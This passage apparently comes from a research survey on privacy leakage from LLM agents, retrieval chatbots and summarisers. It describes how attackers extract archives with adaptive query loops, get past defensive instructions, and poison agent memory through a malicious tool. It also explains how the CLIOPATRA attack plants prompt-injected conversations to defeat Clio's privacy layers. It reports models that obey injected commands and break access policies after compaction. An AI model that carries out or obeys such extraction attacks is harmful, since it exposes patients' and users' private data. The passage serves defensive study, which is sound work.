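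Some of the violations that Fei and colleagues count would not have leaked anything. In these cases, the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that used only permitted columns, which usually answers a different question from the one the user asked. This explains why GPT-5 mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8% when the researchers hid the forbidden columns from it. The model could no longer see that the question touched forbidden data, so it answered with the columns that remained. The dangerous violations, those that returned the correct answer, fell from 43 to about 30 per test run.

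Training the models to refuse worked better but made them less accurate. On the same kind of questions it had trained on, one small model's violation rate fell from about 50% to 6%, but its share of correct answers to permitted questions also fell, from 61% to 45%. Fei and colleagues conclude that the database must enforce permissions by fixed rules, whatever the model does. Park's experiment with a deliberate attacker supports the same conclusion. The instructions of a demonstration agent barred a user from certain tables, but misleading text from that user got the model to open them.

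### Rules that fade in long sessions

Models can also become less likely to follow their instructions as a session goes on. In another of their techniques, Wang and colleagues sent an agent many harmless requests and then one that its policy prohibited. The technique got past the policy in none of the 25 attempts on Databricks and in 24% of attempts on BigQuery. On the open-source agents, the rate ranged from 0% to 64%. With DB-GPT, it was 12% on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 28% on Gemini 3 Flash and 44% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

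One possible cause is that the rule stays in the model's context but influences the model less as more text is added. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a simulated troubleshooting session. Near the start, each model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. An operator who checked only for that number would have thought the policy was still working. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule, however long the session ran.

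Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. No one has tested whether compliance with a ban on disclosing diagnoses declines at the same rate, and models may well follow such a ban more reliably than one on bullet points.

The other cause is that the policy can be deleted when a long-running agent replaces its older history with a short summary to save space, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models in 1,323 simulated sessions. No model broke the policy while it was in view, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of sessions. In a closer analysis of five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the policy and 38% when it left the policy out. GLM-5.1 also followed the policy throughout a long history that had not been shortened, so length alone did not cause its failures.

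Chen found that violations of an organisation's own policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of widely shared safety norms rose by only 6 points, and no model became more willing to disclose a customer's social security number. A model might therefore still refuse to read out Hugo's diagnosis after it has lost the clinic's instructions. But it has no other reason to follow the clinic's rule "never give a total for fewer than two patients", which is the kind of rule that models broke much more often after compaction.

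Violations did not increase when Chen put the policy in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which compaction left untouched. Adding the rule back after each compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens (fragments of text, most of them shorter than a word). Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping policy instructions in place throughout a session.

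Remembering the rule still doesn't stop gradual extraction, because no single answer breaks the rule. The agent also has to remember the earlier totals to notice that the next one would expose Hugo. Compaction can remove those totals while keeping the rule, and the attacker can open a new session without them.

### What database permissions can and cannot fix

To fix the problem of a shared account, the agent can run each query under the identity of the person who asked. The database can then apply row-level permissions, which add a hidden condition to every query. If a nurse may see only patients in X1, a request for the diagnoses of everyone over 70 returns no rows from X2 or X3. The database enforces these permissions without the model, so clever phrasing, planted text and forgotten instructions don't affect them. The excluded rows also never enter the agent's context, so later questions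 can't extract them from it.

Wang and colleagues did not rerun their attacks with individual accounts, so nobody can say how many of the successes this would have prevented.

The manager's case is harder because a query that counts diabetes cases has to read the diabetes column, and an account that can read a column can normally list it row by row. If the clinic withdraws that permission, the manager loses the totals as well. The clinic can instead limit the manager's account to an interface that returns only totals and averages over two or more patients. This blocks complementary groups, progressive narrowing and questions about extreme values, which all need names or single rows. Boundary probing and combined aggregates still work because they use only answers the manager is entitled to.

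Fei and colleagues explicitly exclude from their benchmark the problem of users inferring restricted data from data they are allowed to see. In their example, an employee who may not see salaries may see hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply the two. Permissions control which tables, columns and rows a query may touch, but not what someone can work out from the results.

Lahjouji and Colaco argue that an organisation able to adopt only one advanced safeguard should choose information-flow control. The system labels each piece of sensitive data, and the label follows the data through every calculation, tool and memory entry. A policy then blocks labelled data from going where it shouldn't. Of the mechanisms they compare, only information-flow control addresses both leaks that build up over several steps and inferences across a session.

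Label tracking works well against agent-led reconstruction because the agent does the subtraction inside the system. The result can inherit the data's label, and the policy can stop the agent from reporting it. In attacker-led reconstruction, the attacker reads two permitted totals and subtracts them outside the system, which therefore can't label the result. To prevent this, the system would have to record everything each person has already learned and check every new answer against that record.

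Row-level permissions can themselves create a leak when users are also allowed to see totals. Suppose a relative of Hugo's works at the clinic, and the clinic hides Hugo's row from that employee's account to protect his privacy. The employee asks the agent how many patients have diabetes, and the database leaves out the hidden row and returns two. If the employee reads in the clinic's newsletter that the total is three, and knows that only Hugo's row is hidden, they can infer that Hugo has diabetes.

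## How are documents extracted from chatbots that search a private archive?

To get Hugo's letter from the clinic's chatbot, an attacker needs the search software to fetch the letter and the model to put its contents into a reply, since there are no totals to subtract. To copy the whole archive, the attacker must repeat this for batch after batch of letters without knowing what the archive holds.

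### How the search chooses letters

The software fetches the letters whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, it is the sum of the products of the two embeddings' corresponding numbers.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a simple meaning. But suppose the clinic's embeddings have only two numbers, the first for diabetes and the second for joints, and the software fetches the two best matches for each question.

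| Letter | Embedding | Question on insulin doses (1, 0) | Question on hip exercises (0, 1) | Question on diabetic foot care (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: insulin | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Elsa: diabetic foot ulcer | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Farid: knee pain, normal blood sugar | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Grace: hip replacement | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

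The question on insulin fetches Ben's and Elsa's letters, and the one on hip exercises fetches Grace's and Farid's. After two questions, the model has received all four letters. The question on foot care fetches Elsa's and Farid's again. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the software fetches two letters for any question, even one about parking.

### The extraction loop

The attacker sends a question, keeps whatever is new in the reply and uses it to write the next question. Qi and colleagues split a typical attack question into a part that steers the search and a command to repeat what the search fetched. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a third part, wording that keeps the model from refusing. The command and this wording can stay the same throughout the attack, but the steering part has to change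 because the same text would fetch the same documents.

The earliest attacks used random text from public sources to choose their queries and made no use of what the attacker had already learned. Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, automated the querying with a freely available model and tried to maximise the estimated share of the archive they had reached. Their attack follows keywords, while RAG-Thief requests text that might come before or after a passage it already has. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, argue that both approaches waste questions, because continuing a passage tends to lead away from the archive's subject and following keywords tends to return to one part of it.

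The RAGCrawler attack turns each reply into a network of facts and looks for gaps. If the replies have revealed which drugs Ben and Elsa take but not which ones Hugo takes, the next question is about Hugo's treatment.

An attacker can also write questions whose embeddings are as far as possible from everything seen so far. He and colleagues found that this worked worse than random text. They suggest that embeddings have so many dimensions that a question written only to be different is usually far from every document. Such questions also tend to be gibberish, which doesn't resemble any real letter.

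Coşğun and colleagues nevertheless made a version of the idea work in SNAPRAG. Their attack changes some of the words in a passage it has already extracted, so the new question is unlike earlier ones but still resembles a real document. It prepares several variants that differ from the original to varying degrees and sends the most different one first.

An attack that steers the search well still fails if the model doesn't repeat what the search fetches. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks, each limited to 200 questions, against chatbots built on different models. It compared each result with a perfect attack, in which every question fetches only new documents and the model copies them all. The share of this maximum that an attack obtained was close to the share that the search fetched multiplied by the share of questions for which the model copied a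 document.

Researchers ran the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* on an archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The search fetched 86% of the maximum when GPT-5.1 wrote the replies and 75% when DeepSeek-V3 did. But GPT-5.1 copied documents in response to 99% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 in response to only 12%. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives 85% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 83% and 7% that the attack actually obtained.

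The command and the question can also interfere with each other because the software embeds them together. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolated but Exposed* that adding the same command to different questions makes their embeddings more alike. Suppose a long command shifts the embedding of the clinic's question on insulin from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), and that of its question on hip exercises from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). Both questions now fetch Elsa's and Farid's letters, so the attacker never sees Ben's or Grace's.

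### Coverage, and why it slows down

Coverage is the share of the archive that the attacker's questions have caused the system to fetch. If D is the archive and D(q) is the set of documents fetched for question q, then coverage after B questions is

|D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| ÷ |D|

Coverage counts each document once, however often the search returns it, and questions that the chatbot refuses to answer don't add to it. In the clinic example, coverage is 50% after the first question and 100% after the second. The attacker can't calculate coverage, because the replies don't list the documents or the size of the archive. Researchers read it from the system's logs.

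Each question fetches a fixed number of documents, and asking it later never adds more new ones than asking it earlier, because any document that is new later was also new before. From this, Yao and colleagues prove that an attacker who always picks the question with the largest expected gain will, on average, reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible strategy's coverage with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't know the expected gain. RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth of its network of facts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to RAGCrawler itself.

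The table shows how many questions RAGCrawler needed against a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each archive held 1,000 documents and the chatbot fetched ten per question, so covering a whole archive would have taken at least 100 questions.

| Archive | Questions to cover 50% | 70% | 90% | Coverage after 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer health | 200 | 595 | 1,753 | 97.7% |
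| Patients' questions with doctors' replies | 209 | 568 | 2,434 | 94.1% |
| Scientific papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 | 93.6% |
| COVID-19 research | 1,107 | 4,040 | not reached | 72.5% |

On the archive of doctors' replies, 209 questions covered the first half, but going from 80% to 90% took another 1,451.

Progress is this slow partly because some documents match a wide range of questions, while others come up only when somebody asks about their exact subject, and the attacker doesn't know those subjects. If each question instead fetched ten documents at random from an archive of 1,000, then 500 questions would cover more than 99% of the archive, even with overlap.

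Features that make a chatbot more helpful can also speed up the attack. After 1,000 questions to the COVID-19 archive, RAGCrawler's coverage was roughly 28% when the chatbot fetched five documents per question and more than 60% when it fetched twenty. Some operators have a model rewrite each question for clarity before the search. Across the four archives, this raised average coverage from 69% to 74%, even though the model was also instructed to remove any hostile intent.

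Larger archives take more questions to extract. If the chatbot retrieves ten documents per question, covering a million letters would take at least 100,000 questions. This protects the archive as a whole much more than any one part of it, because an attacker interested only in diabetes can ask only about that.

### Commands and ordinary questions

Attackers can extract documents explicitly, by telling the model to repeat the fetched text word for word, or implicitly, by asking ordinary questions and assembling facts from the paraphrased replies. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed an implicit attack called IKEA, which builds natural-looking questions from keywords related to the archive. At the clinic, an explicit attacker would tell the chatbot to copy out the letters it had just received. An implicit attacker might ask how long patients wait for a foot examination,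 then which treatments they tried first, and write down every detail about a patient.

Explicit attacks work only if the model obeys the command. He and colleagues tested five older explicit attacks, one of which they had adapted from another purpose, on an archive of 1,000 medical consultations. When GPT-4o mini wrote the replies, the attacks copied between 15% and 39% of the archive in 300 questions. After the researchers added a simple instruction to the system message not to disclose the documents, none of the five attacks copied anything.

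With the same instruction, the attacks also got nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only two got anything from Gemini 2.0 Flash (1% and 16%). DeepSeek-V3 followed the instruction less reliably, and four attacks still copied between 8% and 18%.

He and colleagues then built an attack, SECRET, that adapts its wording to the target chatbot. One language model proposes versions of the command and another scores the replies, so each round builds on the best versions so far. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, this preparation took fewer than 16 test questions on average. To steer retrieval, the attack uses random text to find a new group of related documents, explores that group until nothing new appears, and then returns to random text.

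With the defensive instruction in place, SECRET copied 34% of the archive through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46% through GPT-4o mini, 48% through Gemini 2.0 Flash and 49% through DeepSeek-V3, again in 300 questions. A document counted as copied only if the copy differed from it in no more than about a tenth of its characters.

In a further test on GPT-4o mini, the attack copied nothing when it used a plain command and random steering. Adjusting the command raised the copying rate to 32.5%, and better steering raised it to 54.2%. The defensive instruction therefore stopped attacks that sent a fixed command, but did little against one that could search for wording the model would accept.

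An implicit attack contains no command for the model to refuse. When Yao and colleagues tested the explicit attack RAG-Thief on a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, it got nothing from any of their four archives. RAGCrawler, which asks only ordinary questions, covered between 46.5% and 79.9% of the same archives. A system message that forbids copying doesn't prevent implicit attacks, because the chatbot is answering ordinary questions, as the operator intended.

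However, the implicit attacker gets less from each document. Coverage counts a document as soon as the software fetches it for a question the chatbot answers, even if the reply uses one sentence of it or none. When Coşğun and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on their own five chatbots, it covered 38% to 84% of each archive but copied at most 1% of the documents closely enough to pass their test of shared wording.

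Yao and colleagues tested how useful the collected answers were by building a substitute chatbot from them and asking it questions about the original documents. It answered between 38% and 53% of the questions and refused the rest. A substitute built from IKEA's answers on the scientific papers answered fewer than 2%, even though IKEA had covered 51% of that archive. High coverage can therefore still produce a poor copy of an archive. But a single sentence can be enough to expose one of the clinic's patients, such as a line from Hugo's letter saying that he started insulin in May.

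An implicit attacker must also work out which statements came from the archive and which from the model's general knowledge. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the same question to the chatbot and to an ordinary language model without the archive, then compares the two replies sentence by sentence. If the ordinary model also writes that exercise lowers blood sugar, the chatbot's sentence reveals nothing private. A sentence with no counterpart, such as one giving a particular patient's dose, probably comes from the archive. Embedding software rates "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" as almost identical, so the method also checks whether the paired sentences contradict each other.

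### How much recent attacks recovered

Every study in this table used archives of 1,000 documents. Each range runs from the worst to the best result across the chatbots and archives tested.

| Attack | Type | Models behind the chatbots | Questions | Coverage | Documents copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA, tested by Yao and colleagues | Implicit | Llama 3.1 8B, Command-R 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o mini | 1,000 | 16.1–69.3% | not measured |
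| RAGCrawler, tested by Yao and colleagues | Implicit | the same four | 1,000 | 46.5–84.4% | not measured |
| RAGCrawler, tested by Coşğun and colleagues | Implicit | Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 mini, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 38.4–84.1% | 0.1–1.0% |
| SNAPRAG, tested by Coşğun and colleagues | Explicit | the same three | 1,000 | 50.6–97.3% | 50.2–96.9% |
| SECRET, tested by He and colleagues | Explicit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, all with a defensive instruction | 300 | not measured | 34.0–49.4% |

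SNAPRAG was tested under easier conditions than SECRET, so its lead in the last column doesn't show that it is the stronger attack. It had more than three times as many questions, the chatbots it attacked used small open models without a defensive instruction, and its test for a copied document was more lenient. With 2,000 questions, SNAPRAG copied between 69% and 79% of each of the three archives that had been harder for it.

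Yao and colleagues ran IKEA and RAGCrawler on the same chatbots, which makes the comparison fairer. Average coverage was 46.1% for IKEA and 66.8% for RAGCrawler. But they designed RAGCrawler, so they had more reason to tune it.

The same attack can produce considerably different results in different studies. Coşğun and colleagues set up two of their chatbots to match those in the earlier RAGCrawler study, using the same model, the same embedding software and samples from the same collections. The RAGCrawler attack covered 73% of the COVID-19 archive and 84% of the scientific papers, compared with 49% and 66% in the original study. Differences in the sampled documents or the settings could explain the gap. Small differences between attacks tested in separate studies are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

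Better models don't reliably solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also copied documents more often (a correlation of 0.58). A model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's, unless it has learned to recognise them as improper. The pattern has large exceptions. RAG-Thief obtained 64% of the maximum from the Enron emails when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the replies but only 3% with GPT-5.1, whereas the *Pirates of the RAG* attack obtained more with GPT-5.1 than with DeepSeek-V3. An attacker who can try several attacks needs only one that works on the model.

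The attacks are also cheap. Running RAGCrawler's own language model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per archive. Yao and colleagues cite a commercial search service that charges $20 per 1,000 requests, so query fees could easily exceed the attacker's other costs.

### Confirming that a letter is in the archive

Membership inference takes far fewer questions than extracting documents because the attacker already has a candidate document and only has to check whether it is in the archive. Suppose an insurer has an old copy of a letter about Hugo and can use the chatbot of a diabetes programme. The insurer asks about details that appear only in that letter. If the chatbot answers correctly, the letter is probably in the programme's archive, and Hugo is probably a patient there.

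*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach with questions that read naturally. Earlier methods relied on odd or manipulative wording that operators could detect or that query rewriting would remove.

A few questions are enough because the evidence adds up quickly. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of such questions correctly when the letter is in the archive and guesses 30% correctly when it isn't. The attacker asks five questions and concludes that the letter is there if at least four answers are correct. This rule detects 92% of the letters that are in the archive and wrongly flags only 3% of letters that aren't. These figures are consistent with the near-perfect ranking that Nguyen and colleagues achieved with five questions per document.

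A positive result can still mislead. With the same figures, if only one in twenty of the insurer's letters is in the archive, about 39% of the letters it flags are not there.

Chen and colleagues object that membership inference requires an exact copy of the document, which outsiders rarely have for private archives. This limits its use against internal notes, but less so against letters, because patients, family doctors and insurers often keep copies. The attack also can't reveal a document the attacker has never seen, as He and colleagues point out. But it can support the extraction loop, because an attacker who suspects that the model invented a passage can test whether the archive contains it.

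### Extracting an agent's memory

Many AI agents keep notes from earlier sessions in a long-term memory, which the software searches by similarity, as it would an archive. If several users share one memory, any of them can run the extraction loop on the others' notes. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, a supplier of memory software, prevent this by tying each user's memory to an identifier, so one user's questions can't fetch another's notes.

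Their own attack gets around this separation through an outside tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a booking service. When an agent calls a tool, it may include details from memory in the request. A nurse's agent booking an appointment for Hugo might also tell the service why he needs it. The software then uses the tool's response as the query for its next memory search. A malicious tool can therefore run the loop without asking the agent anything as a user, steering each search with its response and receiving the notes in the agent's next request.

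The tool faces two obstacles that a chatbot user doesn't. It can act only when the agent calls it to handle a request, and common agent software allows only 5 to 20 tool calls per request. Its command also has to be longer and more complex than "repeat this", so it distorts the search more. Gao and colleagues get around both problems by placing the command in the agent's memory once. The tool's later responses contain only the steering text, and the stored command can restart the extraction when the user returns with an unrelated request.

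In simulations with agents built on GPT-5 mini, the attack extracted 80% of the stored records when users could trigger the tool without limit, and 47% with 20 triggers. These figures assume that the victim's agent already uses the malicious tool, which gives the attacker more power than someone who can only type questions into the clinic's chatbot. But the developer need not look suspicious when the clinic installs the tool, because they can change its responses later without the clinic changing anything. The attack would also expose patients who have never used the agent, since a nurse's agent may remember details about everyone on the ward.

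## What leaks when a model summarises sensitive records?

The clinic could stop answering questions and release only a short monthly report that a language model writes from the patients' notes. An attacker could then no longer choose groups or steer a search, but the report could still reveal a diagnosis.

If the summary includes the fact that the three patients in X2 came in for routine matters, apart from one foot ulcer caused by diabetes, Elsa's neighbours, who have seen her bandaged foot, will learn that she has diabetes. Rare details like this also distinguish one group's summary from another's, so a model that aims to be informative has a reason to keep them.

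A summary can also describe a single person as if they were a group. Hugo is the clinic's only patient over 70, so "Patients over 70 adjusted well to insulin" is about him alone. A table with patient counts would show a 1 for that group, and a program could withhold the row. The sentence gives no count, so a reader or a simple check would miss that the group has only one member.

### Two reports a month apart

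A report that is harmless alone can still expose somebody when a reader compares it with the previous one. For example, if Hugo joins the clinic on 10 March, the differences between the reports from before and after that date may reveal information about him.

| Date | Report |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Two of our seven patients have diabetes. They are aged 41 to 58. |
| 1 April | Three of our eight patients have diabetes. They are aged 41 to 76. |

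If a clinic's summaries show that one patient joined in March and the number with diabetes rose by one, the new patient has diabetes. Anyone who knows that Hugo registered that month has learned his diagnosis. This is a differencing attack, in which Hugo's arrival created two groups that differ by one person. The attacker doesn't have to ask any questions, so a limit on questions can't prevent it.

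If Grace had joined in the same month, the number of patients with diabetes would have gone from two of six to three of eight, and a stranger couldn't have told from those counts which newcomer had it. The age range would still reveal it, because Grace is 69 and the oldest patient with diabetes is now 76.

Anthropic doesn't consider comparing its published studies an effective way to identify people, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. The people sampled are almost entirely different each time, so a reader can't trace a difference between studies to one person. The company would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time. The clinic's monthly report follows the same people over time, so it lacks that protection. Model-written prose varies from run to run, which makes changes in wording harder to interpret but does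 little to hide a changed total.

Readers can also work out a withheld figure by subtracting the published figures in a single report from the total. Anthropic withholds any category with too few users, but gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to an identifiable person or group.

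### Details that survive an instruction to leave them out

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to omit anything identifying. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, measured how well models comply. They had GPT-4o fill in anonymised hospital records and refugee decisions with invented names, ages, places and dates, then checked which of these reappeared in the summaries. For comparison, two doctors wrote privacy-preserving summaries of 74 of the hospital records.

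The patient's gender was the personal detail that most often remained in the summaries. The doctors kept 4% of gender details, GPT-4o 8%, DeepSeek-Chat 16% and Llama 3.3 70B 26%. GPT-4o also kept 12% of the locations, while the doctors kept none. Most of the genders were revealed by pronouns, which the study's two automatic detectors, one of them GPT-4o, failed to flag as personal information.

A pronoun in a summary narrows down who the patient could be for a reader who already knows the patient's age and a symptom. The study's human reviewers disagreed about whether it was a leak for a summary to mention the illnesses of a patient's mother and father. One of them thought this could help to identify the family. Whether a detail identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows, so no list of forbidden details can be complete.

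*RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that anonymises text, measures the risk of re-identification directly. When the instructions to GPT-4.1 named all the identifying details that the test uses, the risk was still 14% in the easy cases, where the text states such details openly. Summaries can also expose third parties. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* examined models that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Every model put private facts about third parties into the notes, and an instruction to protect privacy reduced this but did not stop it.

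The risk is greatest when a summary quotes its sources. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and published a summary of each group. When the summaries quoted typical conversations, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted text leaked some of it. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted items leaked, about one per summary.

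Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deletes text matching certain patterns. Nothing leaked, but 22 of the 54 summaries were lost. The software's patterns also included the form of the planted text, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle an identifying detail in ordinary words. Mehta gives the example of a developer from Palo Alto who posted about a start-up on a particular date.

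### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

Anthropic Insights, which most of the research still calls Clio, relies on a series of privacy protection layers rather than one instruction. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as meant to catch what the others miss. Suppose Hugo asks Claude why he has been waking up shaky since he started insulin in May.

1. **Extraction.** A small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places, contact details and all proper nouns. The answer, called a facet, might be "The user asked why a 76-year-old man on insulin wakes up shaky."
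2. **Clustering.** Other software converts each facet into an embedding of 768 numbers and sorts the embeddings into groups of near neighbours. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret, since abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger Claude model reads 50 randomly chosen facets from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a title and a two-sentence description that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.
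5. **Audit.** Another model grades the description from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A grade of 3 means that the text might narrow the field to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that fall below that.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich prose descriptions, so they tested each layer for private information instead. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals and 1.5% of the facets extracted from them. It scored almost every cluster description 5 out of 5 for privacy, a few 4 and none lower.

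The auditor's reliability therefore matters for two reasons, because a model of this kind guards the output and was also used to measure how well the other layers work. It classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. About half of these were real cluster descriptions, and the rest were similar ones with invented private information added, such as names, addresses and financial details. The test doesn't show whether the auditor would notice facts that look ordinary but identify somebody only when combined with what an attacker knows. Tamkin and colleagues also warned that private details could get through if several layers failed for the same reason.

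### Turning the minimum size against the target

The CLIOPATRA attack makes Clio's privacy layers fail together. The attacker knows Hugo's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or a public post, and wants to learn his disease. Annamalai and colleagues assume the attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size, can read the published descriptions, and can open enough accounts to hold conversations with Claude that Clio will later analyse.

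Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations, as in the tests. The attacker writes a message about a 76-year-old man with Hugo's symptom and submits it 49 times. The resulting facets resemble Hugo's, so the clustering software tends to group all the conversations together. If Hugo's conversation is there, the cluster has 50 members and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise it has 49 and Clio drops it. The minimum is supposed to hide Hugo among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations.

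A description of that cluster would normally reflect the attacker's own text, which makes up most of it. The planted messages therefore also contain prompt injections that get the extracting model to pass the planted text on intact, and the describing model to include any medical history it finds in the cluster. Only Hugo's facet contains a medical history. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the age, gender and symptom, and looks for a disease mentioned with them.

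On the blog Ted is writing things, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls CLIOPATRA "a new and clever take on an old attack". Like the trackers of 1979, it pads a forbidden group with extra entries. A tracker's user had to subtract the extra people afterwards, but CLIOPATRA's planted conversations mention no disease, so there is nothing to subtract.

### Results by model family

Annamalai and colleagues ran their copy of Clio on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with GPT models. They added one invented medical conversation at a time, for 100 targets, and the attacker had to pick each target's disease from a list of 47. They tested four families of models. In each, a small model extracted the facets and a large one described the clusters. The Claude pair was Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for the model that originally wrote Clio's descriptions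 because Anthropic had retired it. The researchers left the auditor out of these first tests.

| Models running Clio | Facet still named the disease | Planted chats joined the target's cluster | Right answers, including guesses | Answers without guessing | Precision of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 39% | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 51% | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
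| Claude | 49% | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline claim, that the attack can extract the medical history from up to 65% of conversations with nearly 100% precision, comes from the Qwen row. The attacker abstained on 35 of the 100 targets and got 64 of the other 65 right. The 71% figure also counts lucky guesses. With Claude models, the figure comparable to 65% is 17%, which is more relevant to Anthropic's service. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so the Qwen result is a fair warning to anyone who copies the design onto another model.

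The facets already contained much of what the attacker needed. With Claude models, 22% of the facets kept the target's age, 53% kept the gender and 27% kept the symptoms. This happened before any attack, so the figures measure how well a model follows the instruction to remove identifying information.

Seventeen correct answers out of 17 is compatible with a true precision as low as about 80%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on new targets and gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one, all 163 answers across the four model families were right, including 26 with Claude models. The attack is this reliable because a disease normally appears beside the attacker's own details only if it came from the target's facet.

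The method also works on other secrets. In 100 invented conversations, a user asked for an app and included an API key, a password that lets one program use another. With Claude models, the attacker recovered the key from 56 of them. These conversations were unusually easy targets because the user always asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped it survive extraction.

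### More conversations, fewer victims

The attack weakens as Clio analyses more conversations. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it exposed 26 of 100 targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so the number of clusters grew from 20 to 2,000. With more clusters, a small difference in wording is probably more likely to separate Hugo's facet from the planted ones.

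Two successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The result is also hard to extrapolate to Anthropic's real studies, which have covered between 250,000 and a million or more conversations, with clusters of a different size. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, since a system that claims to protect its users must protect the unusual ones too. They are right about the standard, but 2% is poor odds for an attacker interested in one particular person.

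Random sampling lowers the chance further. If a study drew one conversation in a thousand, the attacker would have to submit about 49,000 messages to get 49 into the sample, and Hugo's conversation would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled. The attacker doesn't need exactly 49, though. With 100 planted conversations in the sample, Clio would publish the cluster whether or not it contained Hugo. If Hugo's conversation were sampled too, then about half the time his facet would be among the 50 that the describing model reads. The real service also counts accounts, so the attacker would have to send the messages from many of them.

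### The auditor that flagged nothing

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether Clio's auditor, the last layer, would catch the descriptions that leaked. They gave it the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had correctly identified a disease in the plain version of the attack, where the target's details were in full view. The auditor flagged none of them, whether it ran on a model from the same family as the rest of the system or on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave 94 of them the top grade of 5.

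The auditor reasonably wrote that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic facts, and that the symptoms and diseases were generic. But an auditor that sees only the description can't know that 49 of the 50 conversations behind it have the same author, or that the attacker already knows a man of that age with that symptom. A more capable model would miss this too, unless Clio also showed it where the conversations came from.

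In Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attacks the company wants to withstand, inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition is a harm even if the data never state it. The auditor therefore can't be defended on the grounds that a disease without a name isn't private information, although Clio's instructions list only names, contact details and the like as examples.

Annamalai and colleagues also built a stealthier version of the attack, whose output looks innocuous. With Claude models, only about 15% of its descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of the plain attack's descriptions. It answered for 25 of 100 targets instead of 26, again without an error. It did much worse than the plain attack with Gemma 3 (13 instead of 37) but better with Llama 3 (44 instead of 23). The researchers expect such descriptions to also get past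 human reviewers, but they report no test of this. The plain attack was far less precise against Urania, a similar system with differential privacy.

### Anthropic's reply and the audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. The company commented on how realistic such an attacker was and acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring measures including better filters for sensitive content in both facets and descriptions, and tighter access to the system.

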